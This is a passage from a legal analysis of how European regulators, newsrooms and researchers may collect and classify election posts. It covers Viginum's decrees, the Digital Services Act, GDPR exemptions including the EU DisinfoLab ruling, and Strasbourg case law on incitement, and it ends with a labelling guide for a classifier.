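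### France's decrees on foreign interference

A decree of July 2021 created Viginum, a French government service that detects foreign digital interference, and defined its task. A second decree, in December, authorised the service to collect and analyse personal data automatically.

In its annual report, Viginum (2025) lists four criteria for foreign digital interference. The content must be manifestly inaccurate or misleading. Someone must deliberately spread it, or try to, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. A foreign state or other foreign entity must be directly or indirectly involved, and the operation must have the potential to harm the nation's fundamental interests. A French voter's angry post about the electoral office would not qualify, even if it were entirely false.

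The second decree also limits Viginum to collecting publicly accessible content from platforms with more than five million unique visitors a month in France. The complete list in Viginum's 2024 report has 16 entries, including X (under its old name, Twitter), TikTok and Telegram. Viginum can collect posts that a user needs an account to see, but not private messages or posts in closed groups. Staff first observe a topic and then choose technical criteria for selecting content. Each collection has a time limit. Viginum does not use facial recognition or voice identification, and it must delete the data within four months.

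An ethics and scientific committee receives all of Viginum's analyses and regular information about its data collection. It can make recommendations and publishes an annual report. At the end of 2024, its eight members included a judge, two journalists and a board member of Arcom, the French media regulator. The committee is a safeguard, but it does not appear to have the power to stop Viginum from collecting data. It also sits under the same official as Viginum, the secretary-general for defence and national security.

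The government adopted the December decree after an opinion from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL's *Délibération no 2020-124 du 10 décembre 2020* (2021) had also reviewed a dedicated decree for the tax and customs authorities before they could begin collecting data that people had made public on online platforms. France has therefore used specific rules for this kind of collection in quite different fields.

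Even with a precise definition, the service can still collect material that the definition doesn't cover. In 2024 Viginum detected 259 inauthentic phenomena and linked 174 of them to foreign interference. Staff could only separate these from the rest, about a third of the total, by examining the posts. Viginum's decrees give people a fair idea of what the state may collect, but some of the people whose posts it collects will have no connection to a foreign government.

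Recent changes have mostly concerned resources. Paquette (2026), in *Ingérences étrangères*, reported that Viginum's operating budget had risen from €2.5 million to €3.6 million ahead of the 2027 presidential election. Part of a further €1 million was to pay for AI tools that detect interference campaigns. This funding does not widen the categories of data that the service may collect. Intelligence Online's *La création avortée d'un Viginum du ministère de l'intérieur sous Bruno Retailleau* (2026) describes an abandoned plan from mid-2025 for a separate Viginum in the interior ministry. Such a service would probably have needed its own decree, particularly if it monitored domestic speech.

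In July 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, examined a bill on foreign interference in democratic life. The bill would let a judge order online services to stop the mass artificial spread of certain falsehoods, including outside election periods. It concerns court orders and criminal penalties, and does not expand Viginum's power to collect posts. In its *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026), the Conseil noted that the bill also covered falsehoods with no foreign origin, although the government's impact study described no such cases. It told the government to describe some if it believed the risk was real. A regulator seeking a law for a domestic dashboard should expect the same request.

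### What the Digital Services Act authorises

The DSA requires a Digital Services Coordinator to supervise platforms, which gives some support to the argument that it already has the authority to measure the illegal content they carry. But this argument does not extend to the people who write the posts.

Article 51 gives the coordinator investigative powers over platforms and other intermediaries, and over businesses that may know about a suspected infringement. It can demand information from them, inspect their premises and question their staff. It can also fine a company and order it to stop an infringement. None of these powers is directed at a voter who has posted something on a private account. Articles 9 and 10 cover orders to remove specific content or disclose information about specific users, but the authority's power to issue those orders must come from other EU or national law.

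The DSA does not define incitement to violence either. As the Conseil d'État notes, content is illegal under the Act if it breaches EU law or a member state's law that complies with EU law. A coordinator that labels the voter's post as incitement is therefore applying criminal law, which in most countries is the job of prosecutors and courts.

Supervising a platform involves checking such things as whether it handles complaints properly and follows its own rules, while surveilling speakers involves finding out who wrote what. The same million posts could serve either purpose. A useful test is whether the regulator could still do its work after deleting the names of the people who wrote them. It wouldn't need the names to find out whether a platform was leaving most reported threats online, but if it wants to see which accounts keep posting threats, it has begun to investigate people.

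The coordinator's argument is weakened further because only the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties of very large platforms. A national coordinator that suspects a breach can ask the Commission to look into it, and figures from a dashboard might support that request. This is a reason to produce an estimate, but hardly one to hold a searchable archive of voters. The DSA also lets regulators obtain data from the platforms, so they may not need to collect every post themselves.

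French law keeps some of these tasks apart. Viginum does the monitoring and gives Arcom information relevant to its election duties. Arcom is also France's Digital Services Coordinator. A state centre of expertise gives regulators technical help, and this support has a specific legal basis. JORF's *Decree No 2025-856 of 27 August 2025* (2025) amends the rules on which authorities can use the centre and how it collects data for its experiments.

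### The ban on general monitoring obligations

Article 8 of the DSA forbids authorities from placing platforms under a general obligation to monitor what their users post or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. It carries over a ban from the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000. The article limits only what the state can make platforms do, although people sometimes cite it as a ban on all monitoring of social media. Platforms can still scan posts voluntarily. Article 8 neither prohibits a regulator from running its own dashboard nor authorises it to do so.

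The ban allows orders in specific cases, and the EU's Court of Justice explained how far they can go in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019). A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". The Austrian courts found the comments unlawful, and the Court of Justice held that they could also order Facebook to remove identical posts, whoever had written them.

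An order could also cover "equivalent" posts if the message remained essentially the same and the order identified what to look for, such as the name of the person concerned and the content that the court had found unlawful. The wording could not differ so much that Facebook had to assess for itself whether a post was lawful. Under those conditions, the company could rely on automated search tools. The judgment interpreted the older directive, but the Conseil d'Etat applied the same distinction to the DSA in 2026.

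If a court found that the voter's sentence about visiting the electoral office was incitement, it could order a platform to remove copies, and probably versions with a word or two changed. A regulator could not use that ruling to make the platform run a classifier over every election post and remove whatever scored above 0.8, because the classifier would be looking for a category of speech in sentences that no court had examined.

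A platform that uses a classifier still makes an independent assessment of content, even though automation reduces the work involved. A search tool can find a sentence that a court has already ruled on, but a classifier estimates whether a new sentence belongs in the same legal category. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), a copyright case, the Court of Justice rejected an order that would have made a social network filter all its users' files indefinitely. The court was concerned about the cost to the company, users' personal data, and the risk that filters might block lawful material.

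Critics of public dashboards can draw a useful argument from *Netlog*. If a state cannot make a platform analyse everyone's posts, partly because of the effect on users, it seems odd that the state could analyse them itself. The argument is not conclusive, since a filter that blocks posts does more direct harm than a dashboard that counts them. But it does show that a regulator cannot assume EU law approves of its plan just because Article 8 does not ban it.

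### A rule for the election dashboard

The regulator in the running example has the best case for relying on its existing mandate if it only produces weekly totals, uses them to supervise platforms and discards the posts quickly. Even then, it needs a national law that gives it this supervisory task, and it must show that the task requires the posts. It would be in a much safer position with a short provision that mentions collecting public posts. The EASO case suggests that data protection supervisors will not readily infer a power to collect posts from general words about analysis or support.

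The DSA and a general mandate almost certainly do not give the regulator enough authority to store the list of flagged posts. It would need a national law that permits it to examine individual speakers and complies with the Convention and the Charter. The DSA prevents member states from adding their own requirements for platforms on matters it covers. A law on what the regulator itself may collect would not necessarily conflict with this, but a clause forcing platforms to score posts would conflict with Article 8 of the DSA.

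An adequate rule for the weekly totals might let the regulator collect public posts about the election from a published list of platforms, from the start of the official campaign until two weeks after the vote. It would state that the purpose is to estimate how much incitement the platforms carry, and define incitement by reference to the criminal code. It would also set a deletion date, prohibit attempts to identify authors, and require an outside body to check every change to the keywords or languages. The regulator could then count the voter's post in its weekly total but would have no authority to put the voter's name on a list.

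## The rules for journalists and researchers

Unlike the regulator, a newsroom doesn't need a statute to run the election dashboard, but it must comply with the GDPR, which makes exceptions for journalism and research. A Belgian case about a study of Twitter users shows how far those exceptions extend.

### What the GDPR requires by default

Every controller needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. A newsroom cannot collect consent for a million posts a week, so it will normally rely on its "legitimate interests". The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary to serve it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Reporting on threats around an election is clearly a legitimate interest. Whether the newsroom meets the other two conditions depends on what it keeps and what it shows. A public university can often rely instead on its task in the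 public interest. The law must assign that task, so a private group cannot use this basis merely because it serves a public cause.

Article 9 prohibits processing special-category data, including the political opinions in election posts, unless an exception applies. The exceptions most likely to cover a dashboard are those for data that people have "manifestly made public" and for research, though the research exception applies only where EU or national law provides for it. Under Article 14, a controller that obtains data from somewhere other than the person concerned must tell that person, normally within a month. The dashboard's operator would therefore have to write to everyone whose post it collected.

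Article 85 requires member states to reconcile the GDPR with freedom of expression. Where necessary, they must create exemptions from most of the regulation for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression. These exemptions can cover the lawful basis, the Article 9 prohibition and the duty to inform. National law sets the details, so a newsroom's work may be exempt in one country but not in another.

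Article 89 gives researchers narrower exemptions than journalists get. Researchers don't have to notify people individually if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and national law can limit some of those people's rights, such as the right to object. Researchers must have safeguards in place, usually pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. They must also use data that does not identify people whenever that is enough for the research.

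### The EU DisinfoLab study

The closest precedent for a private dashboard is *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), a ruling by the Belgian data protection authority (Autorité de protection des données). It concerned EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian non-profit that studies disinformation.

In July 2018 Le Monde revealed that a man seen on video beating a protester was Alexandre Benalla, an aide to President Macron. The affair produced an enormous number of tweets, many of them from a few accounts. EU DisinfoLab wanted to know whether ordinary activists ran these accounts or disinformation was inflating the number of tweets. Nicolas Vanderbiest, a co-founder who worked for it as an unpaid volunteer, was also a researcher at the Université catholique de Louvain. He gathered the tweets with Visibrain, a commercial tool.

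The study used data about 55,000 Twitter users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four political communities. One centred on the conservative Républicains and opponents of same-sex marriage, another on the far-right Rassemblement National, and a third on the left-wing France Insoumise. The fourth combined the media with Macron's own party. According to the study's description of the France Insoumise group, overlaps with other groups had caused some false positives. The study also used Vanderbiest's earlier work to look for accounts presumed to be close to the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik.

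Critics attacked the study before it appeared and demanded to see the evidence. On 5 August Vanderbiest tweeted a link to two spreadsheets of raw data, without the organisation's approval. EU DisinfoLab put more files online two days later and published the study on 8 August. The files contained usernames, some of which were people's real names, and one file named users and labelled them "russophile". Some files also included profile biographies in which people had mentioned their politics, religion or sexual orientation. By mid-October the French authority, the CNIL, had received 241 complaints. The Belgian authority took the lead because both Vanderbiest and the organisation were based in Belgium.

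#### What counted as journalism or research

The Autorité de protection des données accepted that the study itself qualified for the journalism exemption. Its inspectors had objected that EU DisinfoLab did not follow a code of journalistic ethics, but the chamber deciding the case replied that Belgian law had not required one at the time. The exemption meant that EU DisinfoLab did not have to notify the 55,000 users in advance, since doing so could have jeopardised the study. Belgium has since limited its exemption to those who commit to journalistic ethics, so a similar group might not qualify today.

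The authority accepted that a study could be both journalism and research, and it agreed that this one had a scientific purpose. But it refused the research exemption because EU DisinfoLab lacked the necessary safeguards. The organisation had no record of its data processing and no public privacy policy. It pointed to five press interviews by one of its directors in early August, but could not show that they contained the information Article 14 requires.

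Looser rules thus applied to the same study as journalism than as science. The authority reasoned that a journalist can cite a tool like Visibrain without explaining how it handles data, whereas a scientist who relies on it must explain the method to readers. This describes the two professions fairly well, but it does not really explain why people listed in the spreadsheet should have less protection from a reporter than from a sociologist.

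#### The breaches and the fines

The journalism exemption did not excuse EU DisinfoLab from all its duties under the GDPR. It should have carried out an impact assessment beforehand, because it was profiling people's political views on a large scale. It had no contracts with the companies whose tools it used. It had not secured or pseudonymised its files, and when Vanderbiest released some of them, it did not report the breach to the authority, although the GDPR requires a report within 72 hours. The authority took no action over the missing contracts and records, because the GDPR had applied for only about two months at the time.

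Publishing the raw files was the more serious matter. The authority accepted that EU DisinfoLab had a legitimate interest in defending its reputation and inviting scrutiny. But the organisation could have pseudonymised the files and restricted access to interested researchers and accredited journalists, as promised in the study. The authority also wondered whether the organisation might have answered its critics by explaining the method clearly, without releasing any data.

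EU DisinfoLab argued that Twitter had told users in its terms that their posts were public and that others might use them for research. The authority replied that users could not have foreseen that someone would label them "russophile" and republish their tweets with that label. The organisation also argued that usernames were already pseudonyms. But a username can often lead back to a person, and nobody had assessed that risk before the files went online.

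Neither exemption covered the release. The authority held that a journalist who publishes personal data must be able to weigh the public interest against privacy for each person affected, and nobody could have done that for so many people in so little time. This standard makes sense for a list of names with political labels. It would be unworkable if applied to every stage of data journalism, but the authority applied it only to publication and had not asked for such weighing when it considered the study.

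The Belgian authority had first proposed a warning and a reprimand. In October 2021 the CNIL formally objected that the number of complaints, the sensitivity of the data and the gravity of the breaches warranted a fine. In January 2022 the Belgian authority reprimanded and fined both EU DisinfoLab and Vanderbiest. EU DisinfoLab was fined €2,700 for its failings in both the study and the release, and Vanderbiest €1,200 for the files he had released himself.

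The fines were low because EU DisinfoLab was a small non-profit and the other party was a private individual. Belgium had also not yet written the GDPR's exemptions into national law. Both parties had apologised publicly, and they had the data destroyed in September 2018 under a bailiff's supervision. Online attacks at the time may have clouded their judgement. The authority treated the number of complaints and EU DisinfoLab's initial lack of cooperation as aggravating factors. The organisation had sent inspectors undated compliance documents and only later admitted that the documents had not existed at the time of the study. The authority said the fines did not fully reflect the risk to the people in the files.

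Either party could have appealed to the Market Court in Brussels within thirty days, but there is no sign that either did. The decision shows in detail how two data protection authorities think, but no court has tested its reasoning.

### Where journalism ends

Courts have considered a much larger release of data, by the Finnish newspaper Veropörssi. In 2002 it used Finland's public tax records to print the income and assets of 1.2 million people, about a third of the country's taxpayers, in alphabetical lists by municipality. A sister company let customers look people up by text message. The Finnish data protection ombudsman asked for a ban.

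In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) told a Finnish court, which had asked what counts as journalism, that an activity is journalistic if its object is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, whatever the medium and even if the publisher also wants to make money. The Finnish court then held that printing almost the whole database went beyond that object, and the authorities prohibited the companies from publishing the data in that manner and on that scale.

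The companies took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017) was the first case in which the Court's Grand Chamber considered whether states can apply data protection law to a media outlet's publishing, according to McCully (2018). The judges found no violation of Article 10, by fifteen votes to two. The Finnish courts had left the companies free to collect the records and keep them for journalistic work, which the judges regarded as central to press freedom. The ban applied only to distributing the records wholesale, without analysis. The companies had argued that no individual stood out in such a long list, but the judges answered that data protection law was meant to address exactly this kind of mass collection and distribution.

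Voorhoof (2017), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, calls this a narrow interpretation of journalism. Finnish taxpayers had to give their figures to the state, whereas the voters on a dashboard chose to post, which strengthens the newsroom's position. But Veropörssi's figures were correct, and a classifier's scores for people's posts may not be, which weakens it.

In *Buivids* (2019), the CJEU extended the exemption well beyond the professional press. Sergejs Buivids filmed officers while he was making a statement in a Latvian police station, then posted the video on YouTube. He said he wanted to expose police misconduct. The Latvian data protection agency told him to take the video down because he had not informed the officers why he was filming them. The CJEU held that the video could count as journalism although he was not a journalist, and that he did not have to prove any misconduct. It added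 that not everything people post online is journalism, so the national court had to decide whether his sole object was to inform the public, and then whether setting aside data protection rules was strictly necessary to protect free expression.

The national court had to make that second decision using criteria from the European Court of Human Rights, which include what the publication adds to public debate, how well known the person is, how they have behaved in the past, how the publisher obtained the information, whether it is true and what consequences publication will have. The CJEU also wanted the court to consider whether the publisher could have reduced the intrusion. Blurring a face would do this, as would removing a username from a story about posts.

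*Buivids* interpreted the directive that preceded the GDPR, which exempted processing "solely" for journalistic purposes. The case note *Annotatie EHRC 2019 5 84* (2019) points out that Article 85 of the GDPR dropped the word "solely", but considers the judgment still relevant. Dropping the word probably helps organisations like EU DisinfoLab, whose work is only partly journalism.

### When software infers an opinion

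Software can guess a voter's party preference from the accounts they share or the slogans they use, even if they never state it. The CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, settled that such guesses can create special-category data. A Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that these included information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation even if the form does not include it. According to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, Article 9 covers any data "liable indirectly to reveal" sensitive information, including political views.

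EU DisinfoLab's four communities would clearly fall under this rule, because the sorting was meant to establish people's politics. A score for incitement to violence is a less obvious case because it doesn't measure party preference, but the stored post usually reveals a political opinion. For example, the voter who wants everyone to "pay the electoral office a visit" evidently distrusts the count.

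In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whatever the controller's aim and whether or not the information is correct. A newsroom therefore cannot avoid the prohibition by arguing that it has no interest in anyone's opinions, or that its guesses are too unreliable to reveal them. The court also held that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that moment, the prohibition covers the whole set. Downloading every author's biography along with the post therefore makes it harder to run a dashboard lawfully.

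An incitement score may also fall under Article 10 of the GDPR, because it comes close to an allegation of crime. Article 10 allows private bodies to process data about criminal offences only where the law authorises it. National journalism exemptions can lift this restriction too, but a newsroom should check that its own country's exemption does so.

#### What a person has made public

The exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" partly solves the problem. In *Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU held that people must have deliberately chosen, with full knowledge, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. Posts on open accounts will often meet this test, but posts to closed groups will not.

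The CJEU limited the exception further in *Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland* (2024), case C-446/21. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a panel discussion open to the public. The CJEU thought he might well have made that fact manifestly public, but held that his statement did not permit Meta to gather other data about his orientation from outside its platform and analyse it to target advertising at him.

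The reasoning in Schrems's case carries over to journalism, although the case was about advertising and a court might be more generous to a newspaper. If the voter writes "I voted Green", the newsroom can rely on the exception to process that statement. But the statement doesn't permit it to infer the voter's religion from other data, or the party preference of someone who has never expressed one. The Belgian authority had reasoned similarly in 2022. It found that people who displayed a party allegiance could expect others to comment on it in a political debate, but that people who mentioned their sexuality in a biography could not expect to see it republished in a file about the Benalla affair.

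#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would change parts of the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited the special-category rules to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of the Lithuanian ruling. The Commission dropped that change before publication but kept a narrower definition of personal data, a broad definition of scientific research that can include commercial work, and a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite efforts to remove it.

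The Commission's proposal did not amend the GDPR, because amendments need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. Operators should check the adopted text, if there is one, before relying on any of these changes. As proposed, the package would leave in place both the ruling on inferred opinions and the journalism exemption. It would benefit research teams more than newsrooms.

### How wide the exemption should be

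The two dissenting judges in the Finnish case, András Sajó and Işıl Karakaş, argued for a wide exemption. They wrote that journalism consists first of collecting and presenting facts, and that the Strasbourg court had never required a journalist to add analysis. They objected to judges deciding what counts as journalism. They also said that publishing more data could serve the public better, because it made the tax system more transparent.

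The case for a wide exemption is especially strong for investigations. Reporters often do not know what they are looking for until they have the data, and a duty to notify the people in it would warn those who most want to avoid scrutiny. Studying coordinated accounts would be almost impossible if researchers had to notify the account holders first. Readers also have good reason to distrust a chart if nobody outside the newsroom can examine its data. EU DisinfoLab released its files partly because people had asked to check its work.

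The main privacy argument against a very wide definition of journalism is that it would protect anyone who publishes a database. Most of the people in Veropörssi's lists held no public position, and probably neither did most of the 55,000 Twitter users. Somebody wrongly labelled as a supporter of Russia may face trouble at work, and has no practical way to correct the label once strangers have copied the file. The Belgian authority noted that the data was still circulating online more than three years later, although EU DisinfoLab had destroyed its own copies.

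The courts have mostly given journalists wide freedom to collect and analyse data but much less freedom to publish it in bulk. This seems better than arguing about who is a real journalist, because the harm depends far more on what someone does with a list than on their profession. The one serious weakness of this approach is that it allows sensitive databases to build up, which can then leak. The first files in the Belgian case got out because one volunteer shared them without permission. A wide exemption for collection is therefore defensible only if the duty to keep the data secure still applies.

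### What the newsroom may collect, infer and publish

In a country with a reasonably broad journalism exemption, the newsroom can collect public posts that match its election keywords. It should rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis and record why it needs the data. It can put a general notice on its website, unless this would endanger a particular investigation, and doesn't need to write to a million people. It should immediately discard any biographies, profile pictures and follower counts that the story doesn't require. If it uses an outside company's software, it needs a contract with that company.

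A newsroom can use software to score posts for incitement, preferably storing the names of the people who posted them separately. The software should score individual posts, not build a profile of each person. Sorting voters by party is much riskier, and the newsroom should attempt it only if the story depends on it and national law clearly permits it. It might be justified in an investigation into whether a party is organising threats, but probably not to satisfy curiosity about which party's supporters are angriest, especially since a random sample without names could answer that question.

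Data protection law allows a newsroom to publish weekly totals and trends if the groups are large enough to hide individuals. An editor needs to decide whether and how to publish each individual post. If a candidate with a large following calls for violence, there is a strong case for quoting the post and naming the candidate. A voter with forty followers is a private person, and their post may be a call to protest rather than to violence. Removing the voter's name is not enough to protect them, because readers can search for the exact words. The editor should paraphrase the post or ask the voter's permission to quote it.

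Critics may then ask to see the data, as they did in 2018. The newsroom can publish its keywords and threshold and explain how the classifier works. If outsiders need to check the scores, it can give named researchers a pseudonymised sample under a confidentiality agreement. It should not post the full file or sell access to a searchable version, since selling access would closely resemble the Finnish text-message service.

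A university team could run the same dashboard under the research rules, but the DSA separately governs whether it can get non-public data from the platforms. Before collecting any data, the team would need safeguards in place, including a public privacy notice, pseudonymised files and an impact assessment. If it also publishes in a newspaper, the journalism exemption may cover the article, but the research dataset would still need those safeguards.

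## Defining the speech to be counted

A classifier learns its category from posts that people have labelled, so the instructions those people follow largely determine what the dashboard counts. Asking them to mark each post as "extremist" or "not extremist" would be a mistake, because European law has no single definition of extremism and people use the word for a great deal of lawful speech.

### Why "extremist" is a poor label

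British police applied the word "extremism" loosely enough to record John Catt's presence at union and party conferences. Russian courts applied it to a blog comment by Savva Terentyev, who, according to Meduza's *As Russia prosecutes more online hate speech than ever* (2018), was the first internet user in Russia convicted of extremism for something he posted. He had written in February 2007 that it would be nice to burn crooked cops, and he received a year's probation. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Russia had violated his freedom of expression.

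The word also tends to describe a person's reputation rather than anything they have said. When the Turkish politician Doğu Perinçek challenged his Swiss conviction at the European Court of Human Rights, the Swiss government and some of the intervening groups portrayed him as an extremist who used his freedom of speech dangerously. The Court was not persuaded, noting that it had twice found Turkey in breach of the Convention for punishing his political activity. It then decided the case on his actual statements. A labeller who knows an author's reputation may find it harder to judge only what the author said.

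A better guide would separate illegal incitement, such as urging a crowd to attack a polling station, from opinions that are extreme but lawful. Somebody who writes that the country should abolish elections and hand power to a general is rejecting democracy but not calling for violence, and the post would probably be legal in most European countries. Most angry posts about an election are ordinary political criticism and fit neither category.

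Speech can be punishable without being extreme, as a recent Georgian case about bus lanes shows, and very extreme speech can be lawful, so these categories do not form a scale running from criticism through extreme opinion to crime. Legality also varies by country. An EU framework decision of 2008 requires member states to criminalise certain racist and xenophobic speech, but according to its preamble, full harmonisation was not possible. In 2014 the European Commission reviewed how states punished condoning, denying or trivialising genocide and similar crimes. Five states did not require the speech to be likely to incite violence or hatred, four required more than a likelihood, and thirteen had no specific provision. An operator covering several countries therefore cannot use a single "illegal" label.

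### How the Strasbourg court reads a statement

Mr Perinçek told audiences in Switzerland that the Armenian genocide was an "international lie", and the Swiss courts convicted him of denying a genocide. In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015, reproduced in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu), the Grand Chamber reviewed its earlier cases on speech that allegedly stirred up violence, hatred or intolerance, and identified the factors that had mattered.

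One factor was the political background. The Court had usually accepted some restriction when tension was high, as during the fighting between the PKK and Turkish forces. Another was whether the statement, fairly read in its context, called directly or indirectly for violence, or justified violence, hatred or intolerance. Here the Court had paid particular attention to attacks on whole ethnic or religious groups. It had also looked at how the speaker delivered the message and what harm it could do. Poetry had counted in a speaker's favour because it reaches fewer people than the mass media, whereas election leaflets had made a hateful message more effective. No single factor settled a case, and the Court called its approach "highly context-specific".

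Applying the factors, the judges found that Mr Perinçek had spoken as a politician on a matter of public interest. His language was virulent, but he had blamed "imperialists" and expressed no contempt for the Armenian victims. The Swiss courts had inferred a racist motive partly from his professed affiliation with Talaat Pasha, the Ottoman interior minister at the time of the massacres, but the Grand Chamber thought there was too little evidence of one. It found a violation of Article 10 by ten votes to seven. The judges disagreed despite having the full file and months to consider it, while labellers usually have only a sentence or two to read and a few seconds to decide.

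Mr Terentyev's comment is an even harder test because its language was violent. Responding to a post about a police operation at a local newspaper before a regional election, he imagined officers being burned in an oven in the town square, as at Auschwitz. In *Savva Terentyev v. Russia* (2018), the Court read this as a provocative metaphor for ridding the police of corrupt officers. It did not regard the police as a vulnerable minority needing special protection. Mr Terentyev was also a little-known blogger with few readers, and nothing suggested that his comment had put any officer in danger.

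*Conflicting conceptions of hate speech in the ECtHR's case law* compares this outcome with *Lilliendahl v. Iceland* (2020) and concludes that the Court applies opposing standards. In the Icelandic case, a comment below an online article called homosexuality a disgusting deviation and objected to schools teaching about it. The comment did not call for violence, yet the Court let the commenter's conviction stand. The difference in targets can partly reconcile the two rulings, since a sexual minority is more exposed to hostility than a police force. Even so, an instruction to mark "hate speech as defined in Strasbourg" would be unworkable for a labeller. This is a good reason to limit the election dashboard to violence, where the case law is somewhat more consistent.

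#### When Article 17 removes protection

Article 17 of the Convention prevents people from using Convention rights to destroy the rights of others. When the Court applies it to a statement, the speaker loses the protection of Article 10, so the Court doesn't weigh the restriction against the speaker's freedom. The Court has applied Article 17 in this way to a writer who denied the Holocaust (*Garaudy v. France*) and to an organisation that called for violence against Jews and Israel (*Hizb ut-Tahrir and Others v. Germany*).

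The Court reserves Article 17 for extreme cases in which the speaker's aim is "immediately clear". Mr Perinçek's aim was not, so the judges considered Article 17 together with the ordinary test of whether restricting his speech was necessary. The International Federation for Human Rights, which intervened in his case, argued that the Court's decisions on Article 17 were inconsistent and that such a drastic rule left too much room for subjective judgement.

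An operator should not use Article 17 of the European Convention on Human Rights as a label for posts, because applying it requires a conclusion about what the speaker was trying to achieve. The operator also cannot use Article 17 to justify collecting a million posts when nearly all of them remain protected by the Convention.

### The Rabat Plan of Action

The United Nations human rights office ran a series of expert workshops on incitement to hatred that ended in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012. The resulting Rabat Plan of Action, in the text cited here as OHCHR (2024), proposes six factors for deciding whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime:

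- **Context:** the social and political situation when the person spoke.
- **Speaker:** the person's position or status, particularly with the audience.
- **Intent:** whether the speaker meant to incite. Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
- **Content and form:** how direct and provocative the statement was, and its style and arguments.
- **Extent:** how public the statement was, how far it spread, and whether the audience had the means to act on it.
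- **Likelihood, including imminence:** whether there was a reasonable probability that the speech would lead to action. Nobody has to have acted on it.

The list resembles the Strasbourg factors, but the Strasbourg court looks at how its factors interact. Under the Rabat test, a statement should meet all six parts before it amounts to a criminal offence, according to a summary hosted by ICLRS (2022), a centre for law and religion studies. The experts wanted a high threshold because limits on speech must remain an exception. They also warned that authorities often seemed to leave real incitement unpunished while abusing vague laws to persecute minorities.

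The Rabat test covers only the advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred. Electoral staff are not a national, racial or religious group, so a call to attack them would fall under other criminal laws, such as those on threats or incitement to commit a crime. The test's six factors are still a useful checklist for assessing such a post.

### The EU definition of terrorist content

Regulation (EU) 2021/784, which deals with terrorist content online, has a narrower definition that is easier to apply to text. It covers material that incites terrorist offences, including indirectly by glorifying them, if this creates a danger that someone will commit one. It also covers material that solicits people to commit such offences or take part in a terrorist group, gives instructions for making weapons for that purpose, or threatens to commit a terrorist offence. (National authorities can order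 platforms to remove this material.)

These offences come from a 2017 EU directive, which lists serious acts, such as attacks on people's lives, and requires a further aim, such as seriously intimidating a population or unduly compelling a government to do something. A threat to burn down an electoral office to stop the count might qualify, but a threat to punch a clerk over a long queue almost certainly would not, although it could still be a crime. An operator who used "terrorist content" as the dashboard's category would therefore miss much of the violent speech that an election regulator cares about.

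The regulation's exception is more useful for the election dashboard. Material that someone publishes for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes, or to prevent or counter terrorism, is not terrorist content. The exception includes polemical or controversial views in public debate. But whoever applies it has to assess the publication's true purpose, so calling something journalism is not enough, and two posts with identical words can be classified differently.

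### A punishable video about bus lanes

On 5 December 2022 Irakli Miladze, a food courier in Tbilisi, posted a TikTok video after riding his scooter through the snow for at least ten hours. He complained that the mayor had ruined a major avenue, and that security officers drove in the bus lanes with impunity while police fined couriers for doing the same. Between these complaints he repeatedly swore at the mayor, city staff and police in sexual terms. The video was viewed more than 100,000 times. The Georgian courts convicted him of disorderly conduct, and on appeal he had to pay the minimum fine of 500 lari, about €180.

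The European Court of Human Rights held unanimously in *Case of Miladze v. Georgia* (2026) that the fine did not violate Article 10. The judges accepted that the video belonged to a real debate about transport, but agreed with the Georgian courts that large parts of it were personal abuse with no argument. They contrasted the case with *Peradze and Others v. Georgia* (2022), in which protesters had directed an obscenity at a construction project rather than a person. They also gave weight to TikTok's reach among young people, the Georgian courts' careful reasoning and the small size of the fine.

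The reasoning about young people is open to question. IRIS Merlin's *European Court of Human Rights: Miladze v. Georgia* observes that the judgment does not mention any minors having watched the video. Mr Miladze was a courier complaining about traffic, and nobody accused him of extremism or of calling for an attack. A dashboard would be badly wrong to count his video as extremist because a court had punished him for it, or to treat swearing as a sign of incitement.

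Two details of the judgment could easily mislead a labeller. Mr Miladze told the officials that "the beginning of your end is coming soon", which resembles a threat when quoted alone. The Court described his swearing as "violent verbal aggression", by which it meant insults, not physical harm. The labelling guide should refer to physical violence against someone, because the term "violent language" would encourage people to mark the video.

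A month later, the Court reached the opposite result in another Georgian case. IRIS Merlin's *European Court of Human Rights: Karchava v. Georgia* reports that the penalty was only a verbal reprimand, but that police had also removed the applicant from a protest, arrested him and held him for 24 hours. The Court found a violation based on the combined effect of these measures. So whether a state may punish someone for speaking depends partly on what the state did, which a classifier cannot determine from the speech.

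### A labelling guide for the election dashboard

The law that authorises the regulator's dashboard may use the criminal code's definition of incitement, but labellers cannot apply all of it to a short post. They can usually tell whom the post is about and what it urges people to do, but usually not what its author meant or whether anyone is likely to act on it.

| Factor | Can a labeller read it from the post? | What else would help |
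|---|---|---|
| Target | Usually, if the post names a person, group or place | Knowledge of local names and slang |
| Call to action | Usually, if the wording is direct | Knowledge of idioms and coded phrases |
| Form, such as a quotation, joke or metaphor | Sometimes | The rest of the conversation, or a linked article |
| Context | Partly | Recent local events |
| Speaker's influence | Rarely | The author's position and audience |
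| Intent | Rarely | Other statements and conduct, usually through an investigation |
| Reach | No | View and share counts, which keep changing |
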